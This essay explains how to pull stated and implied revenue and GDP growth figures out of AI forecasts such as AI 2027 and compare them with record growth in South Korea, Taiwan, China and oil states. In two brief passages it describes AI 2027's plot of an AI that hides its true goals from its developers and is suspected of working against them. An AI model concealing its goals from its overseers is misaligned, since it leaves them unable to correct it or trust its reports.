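# Economic growth and company revenue implied by AI scenarios, compared with the fastest on record

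## What is being compared, and in which units

Some AI forecasts are written as stories with dates, such as the month by which a company reaches a certain revenue or the year by which robots are building factories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes special industrial zones in 2028 where an AI plans production and most new capacity is used to build more capacity. On its own, the economy of these zones would double in about a year. The fastest-growing countries took around seven years to double their economies.

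That contrast compares a zone with a country, so it does not show that the zones would grow seven times faster than anything ever has. Whether a rate is unprecedented depends on what is growing. If the zones made up 1 percent of a country's output and doubled in a year while everything else grew by 2 percent, the country as a whole would grow by about 3 percent, an unremarkable rate. If they made up 20 percent of output, the same doubling would push national growth to almost 22 percent. Trade complicates the comparison further. *AI 2027* explains in a side note that the zones would double even faster early on, because the human economy would ship them goods and offer plenty to "cannibalize". Some of that growth would come from moving existing machinery into the zones.

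### Why the economic figures are the testable part

A *dated scenario* is a narrative of AI's future that ties events to particular months or years. Many scenarios attempt less. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled economies from 2025 to 2045 in which AI either remains a set of tools or becomes a workforce of agents, and they warn readers not to treat the results as predictions. *AI 2027*, written by five people including a former OpenAI researcher, does aim to predict. It concedes that it depicts one of many possible futures, but it is meant to be concrete enough that people could "evaluate years later who was right".

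Much of the story will be hard to evaluate that way. The plot centres on an AI system that hides how its goals differ from the ones its developers wanted. Outsiders would see roughly the same things whether or not such a system existed.

Revenue and economic output are easier to track, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts and statistical offices publish estimates of national output. These records also go back a long way, so a reader can compare a scenario's growth rate with past rates now, without waiting for 2028, and with the actual outcome later.

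The authors consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. For 2027, they think AI progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. They also say that 2027 was their most likely year for AI as capable as people across the board, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A missed date is therefore weak evidence about the growth rate, because a scenario that starts three years late may still require the same growth.

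Figures in a scenario are either stated or implied. A *stated figure* appears in the text, such as the $35 billion that OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company in *AI 2027*, earns in 2026. An *implied figure* follows from the text only with added assumptions. For example, the 2028 chapter of *AI 2027* says "GDP growth is stratospheric" but gives no number. To estimate one, a reader must decide how large the special economic zones are, how fast the rest of the economy grows and how much of the zones' output merely replaces output elsewhere. Different assumptions give different growth rates, and an implausible rate may come from the reader's assumptions rather than the scenario. An implied figure is therefore worth quoting only with its assumptions, and usually as a range.

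### Output: GDP and value added

A baker buys flour for $40 and sells the bread for $100. Her sales are $100, but her *value added*, meaning output minus the inputs she buys from others, is $60. If the miller who sold her the flour bought nothing himself, his value added is $40. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the sum of value added in a country over a period, here $100. Adding up sales would give $140 and count the flour twice.

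AI companies spend heavily on inputs from other companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports figures from the share prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.28 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research into future ones. Subtracting both leaves about $4.2 billion, before any other purchases are deducted. However, national statisticians treat much research spending as investment rather than as an input that production uses up. If the research computing is treated as investment, it is not subtracted, and the figure is nearer $14 billion. Both figures are below revenue, and the difference belongs to cloud providers, chip makers and power companies, some of them abroad.

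Expressing AI revenue as a share of the economy means dividing sales by value added. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI industry's revenue at around one-thousandth of the size of the world economy. That ratio is useful for showing scale, but You and Bye say they leave aside exactly how revenue relates to GDP.

*Nominal* GDP values output at the prices of the day. *Real* GDP strips out inflation, and *real GDP growth* is its yearly change. If nominal GDP rises by 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, real growth is 1.05/1.03 − 1, or 1.9 percent. A country with runaway inflation can double its nominal GDP in a year without producing more, so only real growth is useful for comparing national records. Company revenue is nearly always nominal, but inflation makes little difference for the companies discussed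 here. If revenue triples while prices rise by 3 percent, it still grows by a factor of 2.9 in real terms.

National and world output need separate records too. A single country can grow by importing machines and selling abroad, which the world as a whole can't do, and world growth is an average of fast and slow countries. To add countries' output together, economists convert currencies either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, the rates that equalise what money buys in each place. Purchasing power parity gives poorer countries more weight, so it makes world growth look faster when those countries are growing fastest.

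Growth can also be measured in either total output or output per person. If total GDP grows by 10 percent and population by 2 percent, GDP per person grows by 7.8 percent. Choosing between the two measures is harder in AI scenarios, because AI workers would add to output without being counted in the population. Total output is the better measure of how fast production can expand, while output per person is closer to a measure of living standards.

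The last distinction is between catch-up growth and frontier growth. *Catch-up growth* happens when a poorer country adopts technology and methods already in use elsewhere. *Frontier growth* is the growth of the richest economies, which depends on new technology. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which the richest nations grew more slowly than many developing ones. A very fast rate in a country that is catching up is much stronger evidence about how quickly people can build factories and train workers than about how quickly the richest economies can grow.

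If AI did speed up growth at the frontier, a country that stayed the same number of years behind would fall further behind in income. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares leaders and followers to cyclists who reach a downhill slope at different moments. The time between them stays the same, but the distance grows. A country ten years behind the frontier has about 82 percent of the leader's income if the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, and about 7 percent if it grows at 30 percent a year.

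### Revenue: run rate and recognised

*Recognised revenue* is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules. *Run-rate revenue*, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. The programmer Willison (2026) explains on his blog that companies usually calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. Willison also quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report that Anthropic instead multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two.

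Run rate and recognised revenue nearly agree for a company that grows slowly, but Anthropic's differed by a factor of two in 2025. Its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops 65 billion source says* (2026), while Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, relays a Reuters report that recognised revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion. The figures are consistent because the run rate reflects the annual pace of revenue in December, while recognised revenue is the total since January.

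The run rate and recognised revenue for 2025 are consistent with each other. In You and Bye's figures, the run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year. If it had risen by the same percentage every month, revenue for the year would have been (9 − 1)/ln 9, or about $3.6 billion, where ln is the natural logarithm. If it had risen in a straight line, revenue would have been $5 billion, the average of 1 and 9. The reported $4.6 billion lies between these two estimates. The growth rates still differ, because the run rate grew ninefold during 2025 while recognised revenue for the year was twelve times that of 2024. "Annual revenue" in a scenario might mean either measure, and the reader has to work out which before comparing anything.

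The 2026 figures are consistent in the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports recognised revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Four times that is $46.4 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May, the middle month of the quarter. By the end of July the run rate had passed $65 billion. So run rates are not inflated as such, but they assume that revenue from one good month will repeat for eleven more.

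Anthropic and OpenAI also account for revenue differently. When customers buy a model's output through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut, as You and Bye point out. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts OpenAI's cut at roughly 20 cents on the dollar, though the terms vary between partnerships. So the same dollar of spending can appear as a dollar of revenue at Anthropic or about 20 cents at OpenAI. This distorts comparisons of revenue levels far more than comparisons of growth, because the two methods give different growth rates only when the share of sales through cloud platforms changes.

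### Converting between growth rates and doubling times

Suppose a quantity goes from a starting value to an end value in n years. Its average growth rate g per year is

g = (end / start)^(1/n) − 1

The *doubling time* is the number of years T in which the quantity doubles at a constant rate, so that (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
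|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

In this debate, *explosive growth* usually means world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more. The last column shows why people set a threshold there. Economies have grown by 10 percent a year for ten years before, but ten years at 30 percent would make an economy almost fourteen times as large. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage to get the doubling time works at 2 percent growth (70/2 = 35 years) but fails at 100 percent, where it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

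Small differences in growth rates also add up if they last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists how fast the American economy would grow if AI progressed rapidly. Their median forecast was 3.5 percent a year in real terms, compared with 2.5 percent when they assumed no particular pace of progress. By 2050 that percentage point makes the economy a quarter larger, $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

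The formulas also help identify figures that need checking. RAND researchers report that economies with AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points faster per year, compounding to make them "nearly four times larger by 2045". Over twenty years, a 3.8-point lead makes one economy only about twice the size of the other. The fourfold figure could still be right if it compares 2045 with 2025, or if a few very fast simulations raise the average, but it can't be derived from the average lead alone.

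Most mistakes with the first formula come from miscounting n. Growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 takes one year, even though the label mentions two. Anthropic's growth from $1 billion to $9 billion over that period is 800 percent with n = 1, but mistakenly using n = 2 gives 200 percent.

Short periods can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's recognised revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47 percent in the third, when it reached $17 billion. Four quarters of growth at the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 35, and four at the third-quarter rate would multiply it by a little under five. Revenue actually rose about twelvefold over the twelve months to the third quarter. These multiples differ widely even though they describe the same company in the same year, so a claim of record growth needs to state the period it covers.

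### The procedure

Testing a dated scenario against history takes five steps.

1. **Extract the figures.** Write down every stated figure with its date and its unit. Then work out the implied figures, and keep each assumption next to the number that depends on it.

2. **Establish the record.** Look for the *historical maximum*, the fastest rate observed for a given kind of unit, starting size and length of time. All three conditions matter. A start-up that went from $1 million to $10 million in a year is no precedent for a company going from $10 billion to $100 billion.

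3. **Compare like with like.** Put recognised revenue beside recognised revenue, real growth beside real growth, and one-year rates beside one-year rates. A zone belongs beside other zones or industries until it is large enough to move the national total.

4. **Examine the mechanism.** Find out what held growth down in the past cases, whether a shortage of workers, the time it takes to build things or the pace at which customers change their habits. Then ask whether the scenario's authors give a reason for that limit to go away.

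5. **Judge the weight of the result.** The past cases form a *reference class*, the set against which one judges a new case, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within it. A rate above the historical maximum has a base rate of zero. How much that should lower anyone's confidence in the scenario depends on how many cases the class contains, how closely they resemble the new one, and how often earlier records of the same kind have fallen.

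## Extracting revenue and growth figures from a dated scenario

A scenario's numbers can appear in the story, a sidebar, a supplement or something its writers published a year later, and they aren't always consistent. *AI 2027* is a good case to practise on because it contains many figures, several of which contradict each other.

### What OpenBrain earns

In the website's box of key metrics for 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion over the year and spends $40 billion on computing. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the group that published the scenario, gives run rates of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026. *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, describes a path to a run rate of about $100 billion by mid-2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*,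 the scenario's supplement on computing power, puts revenue for the whole of 2027 at $140 billion.

The three run rates belong on one line: $18 billion, then $55 billion a year later, then $100 billion half a year after that. During 2026 the run rate multiplies by 55/18, or 3.1. In the first half of 2027 it multiplies by 100/55, or 1.8, and squaring that gives 3.3 for a full year. So OpenBrain's run rate slightly more than triples each year. (A multiple of 3.1 is growth of 210 percent, because the multiple includes the original amount.)

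The apparent fourfold rise in the annual figures, from $35 billion to $140 billion in one year, mixes two sources. The $35 billion comes from the website and the $140 billion from Dean's supplement, which has its own figure for 2026.

### Why some readers quote $45 billion

Dean's table lists the leading company's annual revenue as $1 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024, $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. The 2023 and 2024 figures are OpenAI's approximate real revenue, and the rest are projections. Growth slows slightly each year, with yearly multiples of 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3.1. The website gives $35 billion for 2026 instead of the table's $45 billion.

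Both sources give OpenBrain's 2026 computing costs as $40 billion and differ only in revenue, but that difference affects the plot. With revenue of $45 billion, OpenBrain earns $5 billion more than it spends on computing. With $35 billion, it falls $5 billion short before paying any staff and has to raise the difference from investors.

The run rates help decide between the two revenue figures. If the run rate climbs from $18 billion to $55 billion by the same percentage every month, revenue for the year is (55 − 18)/ln(55/18), or about $33 billion. If it climbs in a straight line, revenue is $36.5 billion. The website's $35 billion lies between these estimates. OpenBrain would book $45 billion only if most of its growth came in the first few months.

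Dean's own figures have the same problem. He expects a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026, but a company that takes in $45 billion over a year while growing at a steady 3.2x annual rate would end it with a run rate of about $76 billion.

His annual figures look more like run rates from each autumn. If the path through $18 billion, $55 billion and $100 billion is extended at a steady pace in both directions, the run rate passes $14 billion in early October 2025, $45 billion in late October 2026 and $140 billion in mid-October 2027. This could be a coincidence, because Dean says he built the series by extending a trend from OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024, which was ordinary annual revenue. Still, treating the later figures as recognised revenue probably reads too much into them.

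The uncertainty is largest for 2027. If the run rate kept growing as it did in the first half of the year, it would reach about $180 billion in December, and recognised revenue for 2027 would be about $106 billion. For recognised revenue to reach $140 billion, the run rate would have to more than triple in six months, to roughly $365 billion by December. One possible cause in the story is OpenBrain's July 2027 release of Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that outperforms the company's typical employee. But Dean has revenue growth slowing in 2027, so he doesn't seem to have had such a jump in mind.

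The better figure for revenue over 2026 is therefore $35 billion. The range for 2027 is $106 billion to $140 billion, or 3 to 4 times the 2026 figure.

Dean also calls his estimates of chip production relatively independent of the scenario, while his section on revenue is "far more conditional" on AI improving as fast as the scenario assumes. The $140 billion is therefore an estimate of what a leading company would earn if AI improved that fast. Someone who doubts that premise can reject the number without disputing anything Dean says about customers or prices.

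### Which company is OpenBrain?

OpenBrain stands for whichever AI company is in the lead, not for OpenAI in particular. *AI 2027* invents it "to avoid singling out any one existing company" and imagines its rivals three to nine months behind.

The supporting documents are unclear about whether the leading company is OpenAI. Dean starts his revenue series from OpenAI's accounts and, in one section on who uses the world's chips, assumes that OpenAI stays in the lead. FutureSearch calculates the $100 billion figure specifically for OpenAI. But Dean also says that his projections for the leading company could describe any of the top one to three. If Google or Meta took the lead, he would count only its AI revenue, as if that part of the business were a separate start-up, and exclude other income such as Google's advertising.

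The distinction between the leading company and a named company such as OpenAI affects growth rates as well as levels. Suppose one company has a run rate of $20 billion and another has $10 billion. A year later the first has $40 billion and the second has $60 billion. The leader's run rate has tripled from $20 billion to $60 billion, although the first company's only doubled and the second's grew sixfold. A forecast about the leader can therefore be right while the same forecast about OpenAI is wrong.

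The word "leads" is also ambiguous. In the scenario, OpenBrain has both the most capable AI and the largest revenue. In reality those could be two companies, for example if the one with the best models kept them for its own research. AI 2027 describes something similar in early 2027, when OpenBrain holds back its new model, Agent-2. Anyone checking the forecast has to decide beforehand which company counts as the leader. The one with the highest AI revenue is the more practical choice, since outsiders can observe revenue more easily than the quality of unreleased models.

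*AI 2027* also gives one revenue figure for the whole industry, in a side note where AI companies' revenues triple over 2025. OpenBrain, the leading company, grows at close to the same rate, so its growth does not depend on taking a much larger share of the market that year.

The scenario gives valuations but no revenue figures after 2027. Investors value OpenBrain at $1 trillion by the end of 2025, $2.5 trillion in 2026 and $10 trillion in February 2028. The first valuation is about 56 times a run rate of $18 billion, and the second is about 45 times a run rate of $55 billion. If the ratio stays in that range, a $10 trillion valuation corresponds to a run rate between $180 billion and $220 billion. This implied figure is weak because investors could pay a much higher or lower multiple by then, but it fits a run rate that keeps tripling every year.

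### GDP that balloons

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that some of its researchers suspect of working against them. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down and builds a safer one. Most of the economic material comes after the split, as verbal descriptions and physical quantities.

The first phrase, "GDP is ballooning", describes December 2027 in the race ending. It doesn't give a growth rate, since "ballooning" could describe growth of 5 percent, which would be remarkable for a rich country, or 50 percent. The context doesn't narrow this down much. In October 2027, AIs are doing a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year and economists disagree about the effects.

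The stated figures don't determine GDP growth. OpenBrain's revenue grows by at most $105 billion in 2027, about a third of 1 percent of American output (roughly $30 trillion). Dean projects that worldwide spending on AI data centres will rise from $600 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, and the extra $400 billion is about a third of 1 percent of world output (roughly $120 trillion). If GDP balloons, nearly all of the extra output must come from the businesses that use AI, and the scenario gives no figure for that. OpenBrain could therefore also meet every revenue target in a year of ordinary GDP growth.

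The website also lists $1 trillion for 2026 under the heading of global AI capital expenditure, but the small print defines this as the cost of all computing power in use, including chips bought in earlier years. Dividing it by GDP as if it were one year's investment would overstate spending in 2026 by two-thirds.

### Growth that is "stratospheric"

The scenario describes GDP growth as "stratospheric" by mid-2028 in the race ending and by October 2028 in the slowdown ending, with tax revenues growing equally quickly. It gives no growth rate in these passages, so citing them as a forecast of 30 percent growth, or of any other rate, would be inaccurate.

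An appendix on robot economies comes much closer. In it, the authors of *AI 2027* say that the present economy doubles about every twenty years, and that their story has growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1.5 of them is a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. The authors apply the factor to the doubling time, as their own example makes clear: one order of magnitude would shorten twenty years to two. The doubling time therefore falls to

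20 / 32 ≈ 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months

and the yearly growth rate is

2^(1/0.63) − 1 ≈ 2.0, or 200 percent

So output triples every year, which is growth of 200 percent. Applying the factor of 32 to the growth rate instead gives about 110 percent a year, because a doubling every twenty years is growth of 3.5 percent a year. The difference comes entirely from compounding, so it helps to check which quantity an author has multiplied.

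The 200 percent growth rate is projected to take "a few years" to reach, so it can't be pinned to 2028. Because the appendix is about robot economies, the rate may also apply only to the robot economy until that makes up most of the total. It is safest to treat 200 percent as the growth rate at the end of the transition.

### Robots and special zones

In the race ending, the special economic zones of the United States and China are producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, the same output is projected for the middle of that year. Converting this stated figure into a share of GDP requires a price. Twelve million robots a year would sell for $240 billion at $20,000 each, or $1.2 trillion at $100,000 each. That is between 0.5 and 2.4 percent of the two countries' combined output of about $50 trillion a year. Value added would be lower because the factories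 buy parts and materials.

The other stated figure for the zones is their doubling time of about a year, which means growth of at least 100 percent a year. How soon that raises national growth depends on the zones' starting share of output and how fast they double. If they start at 1 percent of output and double every year while everything else grows by 2 percent, national growth first passes 30 percent in the seventh year. If they instead start at 10 percent, or start at 1 percent but double every six months, it passes 30 percent in the third year.

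The story allows less time than any of these. By late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. Suppose this means that the robot economy has become at least as large as the human one by the end of 2029. There are then several ways to get there in a year:

| Robot economy's share at the end of 2028 | Its growth in 2029 | Total growth in 2029 |
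|---|---|---|
| 34% | ×2 | 35% |
| 25% | ×3 | 52% |
| 10% | ×9 | 82% |

Assuming a larger starting share lowers the implied growth in 2029 but raises it in 2028, because the zones did not exist before then. Whatever share a reader assumes, the race ending implies at least one year of growth above 30 percent. This estimate is more reliable than any based on the word "stratospheric", but it depends on what "obsolete" means for output, since people could be obsolete as workers while the old factories and farms still produced more than the new ones.

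The robot figures are hard to reconcile with the growth figures. If robots made up most of what the zones produced, and were worth 2.4 percent of the two countries' output, the zones would have to grow about fortyfold in 2029 to match the human economy, far faster than a doubling in a year or the tripling in the appendix. The figures are consistent only if the zones mostly make other things, such as machine tools, weapons and consumer goods, or if the robots are worth much more than $100,000 each.

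### The Dow past one million

In the scenario's race ending, the Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies passes one million in late 2029. The index stood a little above 40,000 when the scenario came out in April 2025, so it rises 25-fold in about 4.7 years, almost doubling each year on average. The stock market rises by just 30 percent in the scenario's 2026, so most of the increase has to happen from 2027 onwards.

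This gives a growth rate for share prices, not GDP. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, so the index could soar long before output does. It could also soar because profits take a larger share of output, which is likely if machines do most of the work. Inflation is also unknown. A reader converting the Dow into GDP growth has to guess the effect of all three, and those guesses would determine the result.

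### Situational Awareness and the Citrini memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He considers it plausible that by 2027 AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher. His revenue milestone is for a single big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, to reach a run rate of $100 billion from AI by mid-2026. Adding up the revenue of several companies would make the milestone too easy to reach.

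Aschenbrenner gets the date by supposing that OpenAI's revenue run rate keeps doubling about every six months, as it did from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Two doublings a year multiply revenue by 4, compared with a little over 3 for OpenBrain. He presents this as a naive extrapolation, so it carries less weight than a forecast built from customers and prices would.

He is more explicit about the wider economy than the story of OpenBrain is. He thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and possibly several doublings a year. Even two doublings in a year would be growth of 300 percent. He states these rates directly but ties them to superintelligence rather than to a calendar year.

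*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026, describes a dramatic scenario with moderate growth figures. It is written as a memo from June 2028, which Citrini says is a scenario and not a prediction. AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, who then spend less, and unemployment has passed 10 percent. Share prices are 38 percent below their peak of October 2026. In the boom before the crash, nominal GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. If that means 5 to 9 percent, and inflation is 2 to 3 percent, real growth is between about 2 and 7 percent. Comparing these figures with growth records would miss the alarming part of the scenario, which is about who receives the income.

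### Forecasts by AI executives

In a podcast episode released at the end of October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and hinted that it could reach $100 billion by 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025). He did not specify which measure of revenue he meant. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, concluded that both figures were run rates and put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at $15 billion.

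The growth rate depends on whether the figures are annual revenue or run rates. To go from $13 billion for 2025 to $100 billion for 2027, revenue must multiply by 2.8 each year. But if the $100 billion is a run rate for the end of 2027, it should be compared with the run rate for the end of 2025, which the AI Futures Project put at about $20 billion. In that case, the run rate multiplies by 2.2 each year. Mixing the two measures usually makes growth look faster than it is, because people tend to take the starting point from the accounts and the target from a run rate.

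OpenAI projected less revenue than Altman's remark suggested. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gives revenue of $13 billion for 2025 and growth multiples of 2.3, 2 and 1.6 for the next three years. That implies about $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027 and $96 billion in 2028. The run rate at the end of 2027 would then be roughly $76 billion.

In a later projection, OpenAI expected revenue above $280 billion in 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Growing from $13 billion in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030 means multiplying revenue by an average of 1.85 a year, or 85 percent annual growth.

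Executives also make remarks about technology that sound like growth forecasts. *AI 2027* describes, in a footnote, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as envisaging a century of technological progress within a decade. Converting this to a growth rate requires assuming that output per person rises as much in those ten years as it would otherwise have risen in a hundred. At 2 percent a year, output per person multiplies by 1.02^100, or 7.2, over a century. Achieving the same increase in ten years takes growth of about 22 percent a year. The assumption is doubtful, since a decade of extraordinary progress in medicine could save many lives but raise measured output by far less than 22 percent a year. The figure is the reader's own calculation and shouldn't be recorded as Amodei's forecast.

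### Using the right version

In July 2025, according to notes on its website, *AI 2027* pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers in AI research, by a year and a half. In December, it replaced a graph that contained a mistake. The story still has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Anyone testing the scenario should use the story's dates, though the revisions are the better source for what the forecasters believe.

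The revisions delay the boom. In the scenario, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that, at the pace seen so far, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It moved the estimate to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because it also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The scenario's "stratospheric" growth of 2028 comes after superintelligence, so on the later schedule it would not come before mid-2030.

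Joining two versions of a projection can also create growth that nobody forecast. OpenAI's earlier projection ends at $96 billion in 2028, 1.6 times the previous year's revenue, and its later one has $280 billion in 2030. Combining them implies that revenue grows 1.7 times in both 2029 and 2030, faster than in 2028. More likely, OpenAI had raised its figures for the years before 2030 as well.

Extending an old forecast beyond its last year has a similar problem. Dean projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. In a later scenario, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, growth slows to a factor of 1.25 a year by 2031, mostly because of limits on the machines that print advanced chips. The *Compute Forecast* says this agrees with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the original forecast. Extending the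 revenue table to 2030 at the old pace would therefore rest on an assumption that the group seems to have dropped.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". The scenario describes what its writers want people to do, so its growth rates are conditional on somebody carrying out the plan. It doesn't replace the 2025 scenario, which was their forecast of what would happen.

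### The extracted figures

Revenue growth appears below as a yearly multiple and other growth as a percentage. Where a figure is implied, the assumption stands beside it.

| Scenario or forecast | Date | Quantity | Stated or implied | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | During 2025 | Revenue of all AI companies triples | Stated | ×3 |
| AI Futures Project | End of 2025 to end of 2026 | Leader's run rate, $18bn to $55bn | Stated | ×3.1 |
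| FutureSearch | End of 2026 to mid-2027 | Leader's run rate, $55bn to about $100bn | Stated | ×3.3 |
| *AI 2027*, website and supplement | 2026 to 2027 | Leader's annual revenue, $35bn to $140bn | Stated, in separate documents | ×4 |
| Dean | 2026 to 2027 | Leader's annual revenue, $45bn to $140bn | Stated | ×3.1 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | February 2028 | Leader's run rate, $180bn to $220bn | Implied, if valuation stays at 45 to 56 times run rate | ×2.8 to ×3.3 |
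| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027 | GDP "ballooning" | Neither | None |
| *AI 2027*, both endings | 2028 | GDP growth "stratospheric" | Neither | None |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | End of 2028 | A million robots a month | Stated | None for GDP |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | End of 2028 | Zone economy doubles in about a year | Stated | 100% or more, zones only |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2029 | Output of the countries with zones | Implied, if the robot economy matches the human one by the end of the year | 35% or more, unless the boom comes in 2028 |
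| *AI 2027*, appendix | After "a few years" | Growth faster by 1.5 orders of magnitude | Implied, from a twenty-year doubling time | About 200% |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Late 2029 | Dow passes one million | Stated | About 98% for share prices, none for GDP |
| *Situational Awareness* | Mid-2026 | One company's AI run rate of $100bn | Stated | ×4 |
| *Situational Awareness* | After superintelligence | Economic growth | Stated | 30% to 300% or more |
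| Citrini Research | Before the crash | Real GDP | Implied, from nominal growth of 5% to 9% and inflation of 2% to 3% | 2% to 7% |
| Altman, in Ma | By 2027 | OpenAI revenue of $100bn | Stated, measure unclear | ×2.2 to ×2.8 |
| OpenAI, in Epoch AI | 2025 to 2028 | Annual revenue, $13bn to $96bn | Implied, from stated multiples | ×2.3, ×2, ×1.6 |
| OpenAI, in Ghaffary | 2030 | Annual revenue above $280bn | Stated | ×1.85 from 2025 |
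| Amodei's century in a decade | Undated | Output per person | Implied, if it keeps pace with technology | About 22% |

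## Establishing the fastest growth of national economies

Equatorial Guinea's economy grew by 150 percent in 1997, shortly after a large offshore oil field began producing. That is the highest annual rate in the World Bank's national statistics. It is a poor benchmark for most scenarios, because the country had fewer than a million people and its growth averaged only about 17 percent a year over its best thirty years.

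### Records for one, five, ten and thirty years

Three datasets cover most of the history needed to identify the fastest growth. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the Maddison Project estimates GDP per person for 169 countries, in some cases from the year 1 onwards. The Penn World Table, compiled by researchers at Groningen and the University of California, Davis, starts in 1950. The World Bank's figures start later but are more up to date. Maddison data suit comparisons across generations but are less suitable for finding the fastest recent year, because the project adds a constant correction to each country's yearly growth between 1990 and 2011 to reconcile two international price surveys.

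The record for n years is the highest average growth over any n consecutive years. The table gives these records for real GDP. The Asian figures use Penn World Table data published by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Taiwan Province of China* and the matching series for South Korea, Singapore and China. The oil states' figures use World Bank growth rates, taken from Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* and, for Guyana, from the World Bank itself.

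| Economy | Best year | Best five years | Best ten years | Best thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 15.0% (1973) | 11.6% (1972–77) | 11.0% (1968–78) | 9.6% (1965–95) |
| Singapore | 14.5% (2010) | 13.3% (1967–72) | 11.3% (1964–74) | 9.1% (1964–94) |
| Taiwan | 14.3% (1976) | 12.2% (1968–73) | 11.6% (1963–73) | 9.7% (1958–88) |
| China since 1978 | 10.9% (2010) | 9.5% (2002–07) | 8.9% (2001–11) | 7.2% (1981–2011) |
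| Equatorial Guinea | 150% (1997) | 50% (1995–2000) | 39% (1994–2004) | 17% (1982–2012) |
| Guyana | 63% (2022) | 40% (2019–24) | 22% (2015–25) | – |

The maximum growth rate falls as the period gets longer. Any ten-year rate is an average of two five-year rates, so it can't exceed the best five-year rate. The size of the drop varies a lot between countries. Taiwan's rate fell from 14.3 percent in its best year to 9.7 percent over its best thirty years, which was enough to multiply output by sixteen. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell by almost nine-tenths.

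### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Japan was the first East Asian economy to grow this fast. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2013) dates Japan's fastest period to 1959–70, when output per person rose by 9.0 percent a year. Population growth of about 1 percent a year brought total growth to roughly 10 percent. In the 1950s, total output grew by 7.9 percent a year, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan*.

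The East Asian economies grew by moving workers from farms into factories, investing heavily, importing machinery and methods, and selling abroad. A scenario in which AI plans and builds factories has similar physical requirements, because it also needs sites, power and equipment on a national scale. China is the best evidence of how fast a very large economy can grow this way, and its growth averaged 9.5 percent a year over its best five years.

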